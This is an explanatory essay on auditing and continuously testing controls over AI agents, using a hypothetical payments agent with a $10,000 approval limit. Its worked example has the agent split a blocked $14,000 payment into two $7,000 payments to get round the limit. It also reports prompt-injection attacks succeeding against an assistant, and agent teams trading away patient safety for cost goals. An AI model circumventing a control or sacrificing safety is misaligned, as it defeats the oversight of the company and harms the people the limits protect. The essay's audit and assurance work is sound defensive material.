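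The outline gives some idea of what the agent volume may contain. Its entry on least privilege, the principle that each user or program should have only the access it needs, applies to AI agents as well as people and suggests identities that no other process shares. Another entry warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour.

The sample entries do not include test procedures, because NIST keeps those in a companion guide, SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) describes the guide as a method and a set of procedures for verifying that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the control. To assess least privilege for the payments agent, an assessor might read the list of its permissions, ask the product team why it needs each one, and have the agent attempt something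 the list does not allow.

NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They should help against an attacker who tricks the agent into paying the wrong account, but will probably help less when an agent simply misjudges whether two product descriptions mean the same thing.

A company that buys its agent from a provider usually cannot test the provider's controls itself, but it can ask for a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant writes this report under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It covers the provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively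 over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

A provider could have an accurate Type 1 report dated 30 June even if an important control stopped running on 1 July. A Type 2 report covering July should show that, but its value to the customer depends on its scope. If the provider left out processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised, the report may contain little evidence of how well the agent matches invoices. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has auditors obtain such reports and check whether AI-specific risks were in scope. Providers can also add criteria to a SOC 2 examination. The alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR Certification* (2023) comes with a model Type 2 report that includes its criteria for cloud services.

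None of this covers the customer's own rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that an organisation does not rely only on its providers' audits. A report on the provider could not show that the company's own $10,000 limit worked.

### A test sheet for the $10,000 limit

The rule "no payment above $10,000 without approval by an authorised person" leaves open whether two payments on the same order count together and who is authorised. The auditor and the company need to settle both points before testing starts. The sheet below shows them settled for a control that works, using invented figures.

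| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | An authorised person approves the total before payments on any one purchase order exceed $10,000. |
| Risk | A large sum leaves the company through error or fraud before anyone with authority has seen the request. |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable. The product team maintains the payment tool. |
| Design test | In a test copy, the auditor requests payments of $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001 without approval, each on a separate order. The auditor then tries a $14,000 payment in two halves, a sterling payment worth more than $10,000, an approval from someone without authority, and an increase in the amount after approval. The tool pays the first two requests and blocks every attempt to exceed the limit without valid approval. |
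| Population | The auditor matches the bank's list of payments to purchase orders and finds 412 orders with more than $10,000 paid in the year. The agent's log contains 409. The agent paid the other three on 31 December, after the company had exported the log, and the auditor obtains their records. |
| Sample | 40 orders chosen at random, plus all 14 from the two weeks after the payment tool's only update. |
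| Re-performance | For each order, the auditor recalculates the total, checks the approver against the authority list as it stood that day, and confirms that the approval came before the payment that took the total above $10,000. |
| Exceptions | None. |
| Conclusion | The control was well designed and operated effectively throughout the year. |

The auditor starts from the bank's list because the agent's log may be incomplete. Before the design test, the auditor should confirm that the test copy cannot reach the real bank. The sample size of 40 is an example, since the right number depends on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor can accept.

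Here the auditor repeats only the approval check, which runs in ordinary code. The agent's invoice matching needs a different kind of test because the agent's answers can vary.

Now suppose that the payment tool checks each payment separately. The agent has instructions to pay invoices by their due date. It requests a payment of $14,000, and the tool rejects the request because it exceeds the limit. The agent then requests two payments of $7,000, and both go through. The agent may have split the payment only to complete the task, without intending to deceive anyone.

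The control fails the design test as soon as the auditor tries the same split. A careless test of operation could have made the control appear to work. If the auditor had sampled only from single payments above $10,000, the sample would have included none of the split payments, and every payment in it might have had a valid approval. The auditor instead groups payments by order and finds nine orders that exceeded the limit without approval, worth $126,000 in total, which gives managers an idea of the damage.

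The company should probably correct the tool and also investigate the split payments as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

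A control can also pass the design test and fail later. Suppose the tool adds up payments correctly, but an update on 12 August leaves it in a trial mode that records breaches without blocking them. Someone notices on 20 August and restores the block. During those nine days, the agent takes 11 orders above $10,000. Seven have approvals, because the agent's instructions also tell it to ask for them, but the other four do not.

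A random sample of 40 orders from 412 has about a one-in-three chance of including any of those four. The auditor finds them because the sample also includes every order from the two weeks after an update. This works only if the company keeps a reliable record of changes to the tool.

Four exceptions in 412 orders is slightly less than 1%, and an auditor might accept that rate if the cases were isolated errors. Here, all four had the same cause, which disabled the control for nine days. The auditor concludes that the control was well designed but did not operate for the full year. The company reviews the four payments and adds an alert for any change that takes the tool out of blocking mode.

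### The objection that checklists test what is easy to test

One objection is that auditors with a long list of controls will tend to test whatever is easiest. Confirming that a policy exists takes much less work than finding out whether an agent can get around it. An organisation can then collect hundreds of passes without anyone testing the few controls that matter most.

The AI Controls Matrix partly supports this objection. Its control for agents reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors five steps for assessing customers against it. Auditors check that the organisation has an acceptable-use policy that covers agents, trains employees, approves agent tools based on risk assessments, monitors their use, and requires providers to document what the tools can do. None of the steps requires the auditor to try to cross a boundary.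 A company could pass them all even if its payments agent could still edit suppliers' bank details.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* describes these steps as a generic guide, neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. Its guidelines for customers also require auditors to confirm that the organisation runs red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and acts on the findings. These exercises are better evidence than a policy, but the auditor still confirms only that someone else did the testing.

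A practical test can also be too easy. In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The system was highly accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. A company that tested its payments agent only on tidy invoices from large suppliers could be similarly misled, and might not discover the problem until a small supplier sent a photo of a crumpled delivery note. COSO recommends that test cases include such difficult examples.

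Auditors reply that a company should derive its control objectives from its risks and then choose the tests. In its assessment guide, NIST similarly rejects the idea that control assessments are about checklists. COSO has companies assess each use of AI, design controls for the significant risks, and decide how to measure whether each control works. It suggests asking "what if" questions about each system and documenting the answers so that auditors can use them in walkthroughs. NIST plans to develop its overlays similarly, starting with known attacks on AI systems and finding controls that address them.

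Starting from the risk changes what the auditor of the payments agent looks for. To test the rule alone, the auditor only needs to look up the approval for each payment above $10,000. But the risk is that a large sum leaves the company before anyone with authority has seen the request. An auditor who asks how that could happen will probably think of split payments, and may also think of an employee who splits one purchase into two $9,000 orders. The test sheet would miss the two orders because it adds up payments separately for each order. The company would need another control in its purchasing department, perhaps a review of orders placed with the same supplier within a few days.

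Some risks are harder to turn into a precise objective. "The agent matches invoices correctly" becomes testable only once people have agreed on the right answers for a set of invoices, including awkward cases such as cartons and reams, and on an acceptable error rate. Deriving and testing objectives also takes longer than working through a list. A company can rarely test everything, and if it ranks its risks badly, it may thoroughly test the wrong controls.

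Checklists are still useful for finding risks that a company has missed. After completing its own analysis, the company can go through the matrix's 247 objectives and ask why it has no control for some of them. A finance department that has thought mainly about fraud might discover that it has never tested how it would respond to an AI incident. It could then rehearse what to do if the agent started paying the wrong suppliers on a Friday night.

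## The view that assurance should run continuously and by machine

The August update switched off the payments agent's $10,000 block, and nobody noticed for nine days. A program that attempted an unapproved payment every night would have exposed the fault within a day. Supporters of this approach, called continuous control testing, argue that agents have made it necessary.

A company can manage a yearly audit of one payments agent, but Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* predicts that today's largely manual governance would become the main bottleneck for organisations that want thousands or tens of thousands of agents. Lupo and colleagues add that some agents exist for only seconds. An auditor will not see an agent at work if it starts up to handle one invoice and then shuts down.

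Evidence about an agent can also expire. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that authentic evidence may no longer apply if someone has since changed the model, prompt or tools. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* that a provider can even replace a model without changing its name.

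### The precedent in cybersecurity

Security teams met a similar problem earlier, when yearly reviews fell behind changes in the systems they covered. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) guided US federal agencies on monitoring their controls between reviews. NIST (2011) defined "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk, so a company might test its payment block every night and its list of approvers once a month.

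Continuous, automated assurance has gone furthest in FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US government agencies. Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, draws on experience as a participant to describe the older route, in which a provider wrote a security plan that often exceeded 800 pages and an outside assessor reviewed the controls once a year. In March 2025, FedRAMP launched a new route, 20x, which replaces most of the writing with machine-readable evidence. The first pilot had 51 requirements, such as limiting traffic into and out of every system, and aimed to automate the checks for at least 80% of them.

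For the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to complete their machine checks at least every seven days, or every three at the stricter level. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the new route beyond the pilots and set the old one to close to new applicants on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP's current certification rules (2026) require providers in the second-highest class to have at least two automated methods for each security indicator and six months of past results. The highest class needs four methods and 18 months. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) treat an out-of-date description of a control as a vulnerability, which the provider has to fix like any other.

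FedRAMP's experience shows that frequent automated checks are practical for cloud services. Teuscher needed only one or two engineers for a pilot submission, though the paper does not measure whether the services became more secure. The comparison with agents is weaker where judgement is needed. A program can read a firewall setting and check whether it is right, but there is no setting it could read to determine whether the payments agent was right to accept cartons as reams.

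### The Trustworthy AI Posture method

In cybersecurity, an organisation's "posture" is the current state of its controls, as shown by repeated checks. Alongside their benchmark of thirteen frameworks, Lupo and colleagues proposed the Trustworthy AI Posture method (TAIP) to give AI systems an equivalent.

The method starts with a claim that management will vouch for, such as "The payments agent pays only what the company owes." Staff split the claim into objectives, each for a particular part of the system and stage of its life, and list the risks to each. They link every risk to a source of evidence that records success or failure with a timestamp. They also set an expected success rate, such as preventing hallucinations in 98% of observed events, and weight each item by importance.

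These choices form a tree, with the claim at the top and the tests at the bottom. A program (or a person with a spreadsheet) works upwards. A test's score is the share of its results that succeeded during the period. Every item above the tests gets the weighted average of the items below it:

*s* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …, where the weights *w* add up to 1.

At each level, the program compares the score with the threshold and passes or fails the item. A fail creates an exception record and an obligation to fix the problem. At the top level, the program compares the final score with the level the board or a regulator accepts, and reports green, amber or red. The cycle repeats on a schedule or after an event such as a change of model.

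The calculation stays the same whatever the rules are. A company that has to satisfy both Australian and European requirements can write a separate tree for each and use the same program.

### Australian guardrails and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Lupo and colleagues demonstrate the method on FairOrg, a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff. FairOrg is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, together with an agent called PolicyHelper. Under one of Australia's voluntary AI guardrails, organisations should protect their AI systems and govern their data. The board turns this into a claim that Copilot and PolicyHelper "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle." Seven tests provide the evidence for this claim.

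| Branch and its weight | Test | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (0.60) | Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Data | Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Data | The audit log captures every interaction | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Data | Controls on unapproved AI services are active | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| User interaction (0.40) | The agent resists automated attacks | 0.50 | 0.70 |
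| User interaction | Live protection against abusive prompts is active | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| User interaction | Users need a second login factor and an approved device | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The data branch scores 0.85 and passes its threshold of 0.80. The user interaction branch scores 0.77 and fails, mainly because three of ten attempts to inject malicious instructions succeeded. The overall score is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77, or 0.818. The board accepts any score of 0.80 or higher, so the result is "Green with Exceptions".

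FairOrg is fictional, so the example mainly demonstrates the arithmetic. It does not show that a real company's security tools would deliver complete evidence, or that the result would match an experienced auditor's opinion. It also covers only one cycle, although the method's main claimed advantage is repetition. The scores measure different things, such as the share of files with labels and the share of attacks that failed, and it is hard to say how many labelled files should make up for one successful attack.

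### A working version for a code auditor

In the later paper on software delivery, Lupo and colleagues implemented the method in software and tested it on RepoAudit, an AI agent that searches code for bugs. Companies can use such agents to decide whether to accept a change to their software. TAIP checks whether the evidence still justifies relying on RepoAudit for that decision.

The researchers ran RepoAudit 80 times, 40 on each of two OpenAI models, and kept the records. When they applied a stricter policy to the same records, the result went from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". When they changed the model, the software set aside the evidence from the old one and reported "inconclusive".

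Recalculating the result after a change of policy took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one case and 1.62 seconds for 1,000 cases on a single worker process. The researchers had set a limit of five seconds for the 1,000 cases beforehand. Those cases were copies of one set of evidence, and the timings leave out RepoAudit's own runs. The timings show that the calculation is fast, but its speed was never the main concern. A company that changes its model would learn quickly that its old evidence no longer counts, but would then have to wait for new tests.

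### ProofWeave

TAIP depends on evidence that someone else collects. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ProofWeave*, propose a way to collect it. They start from the observation that an agent's harmless-looking answer can have several explanations. The agent may never have tried anything risky, a control may have blocked the attempt, or the attempt may have succeeded and left little trace. To find out which, a reviewer normally has to match the agent's log with the control's log and work out which policy applied at the time.

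ProofWeave joins these records when the action happens. For a $14,000 payment, one signed record would hold the agent's request, the payment tool's decision, and the limit and list of approvers in force at the time. The record goes into a ledger that accepts additions but no edits. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering is detectable. To protect privacy, the ledger leaves out full prompts and passwords by default.

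A program builds a map of linked events from the ledger and runs its tests as records arrive. It can check, for instance, whether the right control examined an action, whether the decision followed the policy in force at the time, and whether every required check finished. The result is pass, fail or indeterminate. It is fail if a required check did not take place, and indeterminate if evidence is missing or the run stopped early.

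The figures for ProofWeave are estimates for a project with 101 records of actions and 101 of control decisions. Matching the two sets afterwards could take up to 10,201 comparisons, one for every possible pair, while ProofWeave checks one ready-made link in about 26 steps. The 10,201 comparisons are a worst case, since ordinary logs that share a payment number would need far fewer. Estimated storage falls from 0.79 to 0.15 mebibytes. The paper lists the outcomes expected from the prototype in six situations, including an altered record and a missing check, but reports no detection rates or running times. The ledger can show who submitted a record and whether anyone changed it, but not whether the record was true.

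### An automated test of the $10,000 limit

A program can continuously test the payments agent with the same objective as the auditor's test sheet. It runs every night and after every change to the payment tool, and the company accepts no failures. It first requests a $14,000 payment, without approval, to an invented supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. It does this in the live tool because a test copy might block payments that the live tool would let through. It then totals the payments on the bank's list by order and looks for a valid earlier approval for each order above $10,000.

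| What the program finds | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool refuses the dummy payment, and every order above $10,000 has a valid approval | Pass | None |
| The tool accepts the dummy payment, or an order has no approval although the records are complete | Fail | The agent stops paying, and the head of accounts payable gets an alert |
| Approval records have stopped arriving | Inconclusive | Payments that need approval wait |
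| Someone has changed the payment tool since the last dummy payment | Inconclusive | The program repeats the test immediately |

On 12 August, the update triggers the test. The tool is in trial mode, so the dummy payment goes through to the company's own account. The agent stops, and the product team restores the block that afternoon rather than on 20 August.

Suppose the approval records stop arriving at 2 p.m. one Tuesday because someone has changed a password. A program that only looked for failures in the records it had would find none and report a pass every night until someone fixed the feed. To prevent this, the approval system sends a short message every five minutes, even when nobody has approved anything, so missing messages indicate a broken feed rather than a lack of approvals. The bank's list provides a second warning because it shows three orders above $10,000 that day, while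 the program has an approval for only one. The other two may have lacked approval, or their records may be missing, so the result is inconclusive.

The company should decide beforehand what happens while the feed is down. In TAIP, the company's policy determines whether an action waits or goes ahead as a recorded exception. Here, large payments wait, because a late payment costs less than a fraudulent one, and small invoices continue as usual. When the feed returns, the program tests the missing hours and adds a pass or a fail, but keeps the record of the gap.

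The test does not cover whether the agent matched the invoices correctly. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes checks with a similar limit. They run on a schedule and after changes, and are meant to catch operational failures before users rely on bad output, not to prove that everything an agent produces is right.

### Objections and replies

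A program applies a bad threshold as consistently as a good one. If the company had required valid approvals for 99% of large orders over the year, it would have passed despite the nine-day failure in August, when the rate was only 64%. The choice of period therefore matters as much as the percentage. Thresholds at different levels can also conflict. In the example Lupo and colleagues use to introduce TAIP, the only risk in the tree scores 90% and fails its threshold of 95%, but the claim above it is rated green because the threshold for green is 90%.

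Supporters reply that management at least has to write its thresholds down, where others can challenge them. If someone shows that a threshold was too low, the company can raise it and recalculate the old results, as happened in the RepoAudit experiment. This is an advantage over an auditor's unrecorded judgement, but someone still has to notice that the threshold is wrong.

Averages can hide a serious failure. FairOrg's board claimed that its system resisted attacks. Tests found that it did not resist them well enough, yet the overall result was still green. With FairOrg's weights, perfect scores for data protection would have kept the result green even if eight of the ten attacks had succeeded. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge the danger and reply that the exception remains visible beside the overall result, but a busy director may look only at the colour. The later version of TAIP handles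 this better by letting a company mark a branch as mandatory, so that one failure there makes the whole claim fail. For the payments agent, the approval limit should be mandatory.

The monitoring system needs testing as well. If an administrator adds the invented supplier to the payment tool's blocked list, the tool will refuse the dummy payment every night, even with the limit switched off. TAIP would not detect this, because it relies on the evidence it receives. FedRAMP's pilot rules addressed the problem by treating a breakdown in the checks as a vulnerability and by having assessors test whether the automated checks were effective and complete. In its recap of the second pilot, however, FedRAMP (2026) noted that assessors were unsure how much depth and coverage was needed. NIST's *Assessing ISCM Programs* offers a method for reviewing an entire monitoring programme. For the payments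 agent, an auditor could switch off the limit in a copy with the same settings, run the program there, and see whether it reports a failure.

Even when automated test results are reliable, they are not assurance in the strict sense, because the company chose the tests, set the thresholds and ran the program. Few supporters claim otherwise. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable rules for agents, combines automated audits after each deployment with later reviews by internal or external auditors. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes monitoring during operation as necessary but no substitute for other evidence. Deloitte lists independent assurance among the tasks that remain manual "for now".

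FedRAMP has also kept its outside assessors. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a yearly independent assessment for all but the lowest class of service. On the new route, each assessment must cover every security indicator, whereas the old route lets assessors spread its much longer list of controls over three years. Assessors must examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. An auditor of the payments agent could likewise confirm that the nightly program catches failures and then use its results for all 412 large orders instead of a sample of 40.

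## Who is responsible for governance and who for testing

The company should divide the work of testing the payments agent before the agent pays its first invoice. If the product team writes and runs the nightly test and reports the results to the board, the board is relying on the builders' opinion of their own work, because the same team built the payment tool. Having internal auditors run the test would make it one of the company's controls, and they could no longer give an independent opinion on it.

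### How the two programmes differ

Governance and testing deal with the same controls, but they have different purposes and tend to go wrong in different ways.

| | Governance framework | Testing programme |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide which risks are acceptable, which controls must exist and who answers for them | Find out whether each control is well designed and runs |
| Level of detail | A whole company or class of agents, such as "a person approves large payments" | One control, such as the block on a $10,001 payment without approval |
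| Timing | Mostly before release, then after significant changes | Before release for design, then nightly, monthly or yearly for operation |
| Owner | The board and senior managers, with advice from risk staff | Managers for routine tests, auditors for the independent conclusion |
| Output | Policies, limits, named owners, and a list of risks and controls | Test results, exceptions and a conclusion |
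| Typical failure | Nobody runs the controls that the policy describes | Staff test one control thoroughly and overlook a more serious risk |

Testing cannot make up for leaving a risk off the list, as once happened with duplicate invoices. Whoever keeps the list has to notice the omission, perhaps after a supplier returns a duplicate payment.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a governance failure. For each AI project, Ontario's ministries complete a workbook, a steering committee endorses the project, and a council of senior officials approves it. But the ministry in charge had not yet set roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects after endorsement, so nobody was responsible for checking on them later.

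### Duties for the payments agent

The table divides the work on the $10,000 limit.

| Task | Who does it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Define the objective | Head of accounts payable | Risk staff challenge it, and the finance director approves the limit |
| Run the control | The product team maintains the payment tool, and authorised finance staff approve large payments | The head of accounts payable answers for the result |
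| Keep the evidence | IT security stores the logs and approvals | The product team makes sure the tool records the agreed events |
| Test routinely | The product team runs the nightly program | Risk staff check that it covers the listed risks |
| Test independently | Internal audit | The external auditor does separate work for the opinion on the accounts |
| Accept the remaining risk | Finance director, within limits set by the board | The board decides on anything larger |
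| Fix exceptions | The product team repairs the tool, and the head of accounts payable deals with the wrong payments | Internal audit retests the control |

The head of accounts payable defines the objective because they know the process and answer for its losses. The engineers know more about what the tool can do, but they should not decide how much money can leave the company without approval.

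The external auditor's tests serve the readers of the accounts, and managers cannot count them as one of their own controls. The auditor may also do little work on the payments agent if the sums it pays are small compared with the company's accounts.

The board sets a limit on how much risk the company will take and checks that managers stay within it. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper for banks and other financial institutions, recommends a similar role for boards and senior managers, along with clear responsibilities throughout the organisation. The practices are not binding, and smaller or simpler institutions may apply only the relevant ones. A company with five finance staff could not give every task in the table to a different person, but it could assign several tasks to one person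 and pay an outside accountant for the independent test.

Many boards seem to have approved AI spending without deciding how AI should be governed. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), three in four business leaders said their boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% said their boards had not set expectations for governing AI. Executives also disagree about the risks, with 54% of chief operating officers but only 20% of chief information and technology officers worried about regulatory uncertainty over agents. If these groups divide governance and testing duties informally, those who deploy an agent may see little reason to build a control that those who depend on the agent consider essential.

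### What governance staff should hand to testers

Before testing starts, the people who run the governance framework should give the testers the agent inventory, a map from risks to controls, the locations of the evidence, a list of known gaps, and the change history. Deloitte recommends agreeing on evidence early, and this handover is a good time to do it.

The inventory should cover every agent that handles payments. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) recommends including agents that business staff have built with simple tools, which the IT department may not know about. Testers should not assume the list is complete. In a survey of large US companies by the accounting firm EY, 26% of respondents said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

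If the map shows that the block in the payment tool is the only protection against several serious risks, the auditor should test that block first. The evidence locations should be specific enough for someone outside the finance department to use. "Approvals are in the workflow system" is less helpful than the name of the report, the person who grants access and the date when the system deletes old entries.

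Testers who know the existing gaps don't have to rediscover them and can find the temporary measures that need testing. If the duplicate check cannot yet recognise "INV-1043" as invoice 1043, and a clerk is reviewing such cases by hand, the auditor should test the clerk's review. The change history shows the auditor where to look more closely, as it did for the two weeks after the August update.

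Acciarri and Sullivan suggest asking whether the company could reconstruct a randomly chosen transaction, from its start to its entry in the accounts, across every system involved. The finance department can rehearse for the audit by trying this on a few payments beforehand. If finding one approval takes three people a week, the department still has time to fix the problem.

### How test results change the framework

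Repairing one tool may leave the cause of the failure in place. After the August failure, the product team restored the $10,000 block and the company added an alert. But the team may have been following the company's rules for updates when it switched off the block. If so, risk staff should change the rules for every agent that can spend money, for example by requiring a test of every affected control before an updated tool can make payments.

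Other findings affect different parts of the framework. The split payments showed that the objective was too vague, so the head of accounts payable rewrote it to cover the total on each order. If an employee splits one purchase into two $9,000 orders and the map doesn't include that risk, the company needs to add it, with a control and an owner in the purchasing department. If the auditor finds that approvals took place but the system has deleted the records, the company needs to keep them longer.

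Each finding should have an owner and a deadline, and someone who did not make the repair should retest the control. If the finance director decides that a repair costs more than the likely loss, the director should sign a record of the accepted risk. The record should have an expiry date so that someone reconsiders the decision when payment volume has grown. The unresolved finding then goes on the list of known gaps for the next handover.

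Risk staff should also compare findings across agents. If three agents each lose a control after an update in the same year, the company probably has a problem with its release process, and repairing each agent separately will not solve it.

### Why the people who run a control should not judge it

People who design a control tend to test it the way they imagined others would use it. An engineer who assumed that a payment limit applied to each payment would probably not think to test it with split payments.

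They also have a stake in the result. An exception may delay a release or count against the head of accounts payable at the end of the year. A manager can be honest and still find it easier to accept an innocent explanation for a missing approval. Even if the manager judges every case correctly, a supplier, lender or regulator has no way of knowing that.

The company should still have its engineers test their own work. They know the tool well and can find faults before release, when repairs are cheap. Their results can also help the auditor decide what to examine. But the final conclusion should come from someone who did not design, run or repair the control. If an internal auditor helped write the $10,000 rule, a colleague who had no part in it should assess it. How much separation is enough depends on who will rely on the conclusion.

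### Whether auditors should repeat automated tests

If the product team already runs automated tests every night, the internal auditor has to decide whether to repeat them. Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem*, from the firm's UK practice, predicts that auditors will repeat fewer tests. Business and technology teams would run the automated tests, while risk staff, internal auditors and outside firms would assess the governance framework "rather than re-performing technical testing" that the automated systems had already done. These reviewers would check, for example, whether the monitoring covers the right risks and collects complete evidence.

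Deloitte's main reason is again scale, because testing tens of thousands of uses for agents by traditional methods would take too much work to sustain. The firm would leave some decisions to people, including whether to accept the risk of a high-risk use and who owns each system.

Deloitte expects companies with strong engineering teams to automate their own tests and then pay for independent assurance over the whole arrangement. Deloitte sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction, and that service would become more valuable to it as automation makes routine testing cheaper. The argument could still be right, and an audit firm could also make money by repeating tests unnecessarily. But the article gives no data on how often a review of the framework catches a failed control.

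Re-performance is useful because a program and the control it tests may contain the same mistake. If the engineer who overlooked split payments in the control also wrote the nightly program that tests it, the program would report a pass every night. An auditor reviewing the framework would find a named owner, a sensible objective, complete logs and a year of passes, but could find the error in an afternoon by taking a few orders from the bank's list and adding up the payments.

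Deloitte's position leaves some room for auditors to do their own testing. Deloitte wants them to confirm that controls and guardrails "have been implemented correctly", which is hard to do without testing any of them. It also expects that organisations with complex or high-risk uses will still need technical tests. The payments agent moves money, so the auditor should recalculate a sample from the original records as well as check the nightly program. For an agent that books meeting rooms, reviewing the framework and the program's results would probably be enough.

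### Model providers, agent vendors and customers

The company may depend on two others for its payments agent: a model provider that trains the language model, and an agent vendor that builds the agent around that model and connects it to accounting software. The provider is best placed to test a new version of the model before release, and the vendor to test its own code and hosting, but neither can decide who at the company may approve a $14,000 payment.

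A vendor's assurance report, such as a SOC 2 report, may cover the vendor's systems but exclude the model provider's. The customer then needs either separate evidence about the model or enough testing of its own on the agent. Such reports often list controls that the vendor expects its customers to run, such as removing access when an employee leaves. A customer that doesn't read the list may be responsible for controls it doesn't know about. The period the report covers may also end months before the customer's financial year ends, and the vendor may have changed models since then.

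Some vendors provide no report. Ontario's public bodies approved 20 vendors of AI systems that write medical notes for doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of them had not submitted a third-party audit report, a SOC report or a certificate for ISO 27001, the information-security standard. Five had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the tender required. Evaluators had also noticed errors, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved systems.

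A test report helps only if the customer reads it critically. The vendor of a service that checks identities by facial recognition gave the Ontario ministry its test results, but the sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. The ministry did not address these gaps, so some groups might face more rejections or delays when using government services online.

Several controls remain with the customer whatever the vendor's report covers:

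- the payment limit and the list of people who can approve exceptions
- the accuracy of suppliers' bank details
- the permissions that the agent receives in the company's systems
- the decision to keep using the agent after a change of model, and the tests behind it
- the plan for paying suppliers if the agent or its vendor stops working

To make these controls easier to run, the company should ask for a contract that includes notice before the model changes, access to the agent's logs, a new assurance report each year, and help with investigating wrong payments. If the vendor refuses to give notice of model changes, the company could run a set of test invoices every night and investigate when the results change. Boards may not be paying much attention to AI risks from third parties. Schellman (2026), a firm that audits and certifies AI governance, surveyed 525 US professionals and found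 that only 36% of boards regularly discussed these risks.

### Teams of agents

Responsibility can also become unclear when several agents share a task. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work at PwC, describe a technology company whose agents in four separate systems handled sales, revenue, purchasing and pay. Each agent had passed its access review. After nine months, internal auditors found 87 deals on which the company had paid more commission than it earned. This happened because no control covered the whole transaction. PwC sells help with such problems and does not name the company, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

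*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, on tasks where safety conflicted with business goals. In the main experiments, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice, since they could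 not meet both.

Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or assume that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

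The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm to patients, or try to fix the harm they noticed. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation is less certain for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

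Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work. Having a lead made it more likely that someone would test the whole program. The specification did not, but it seemed to make the agents more cautious in their own parts. Even together, the two measures closed only part of the gap for one model on the news task.

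Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models and used another AI model to judge from the transcripts whether agents had tested the system or ignored a problem. Their tasks also forced agents to choose between two goals, whereas a payments system can usually be both safe and punctual. The findings still give companies a good reason to test a team of agents as a whole and to make one agent or person responsible for the complete result.

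If separate agents capture, validate, propose and execute payments, a fifth agent could follow each payment from invoice to bank. It should be able to stop a payment but not make or change one, because an agent with authority over every step would undo the separation of duties. The company would also need to test this agent as another control, and the head of accounts payable would still be responsible for what the team paid.

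### Surveys of policies and testing

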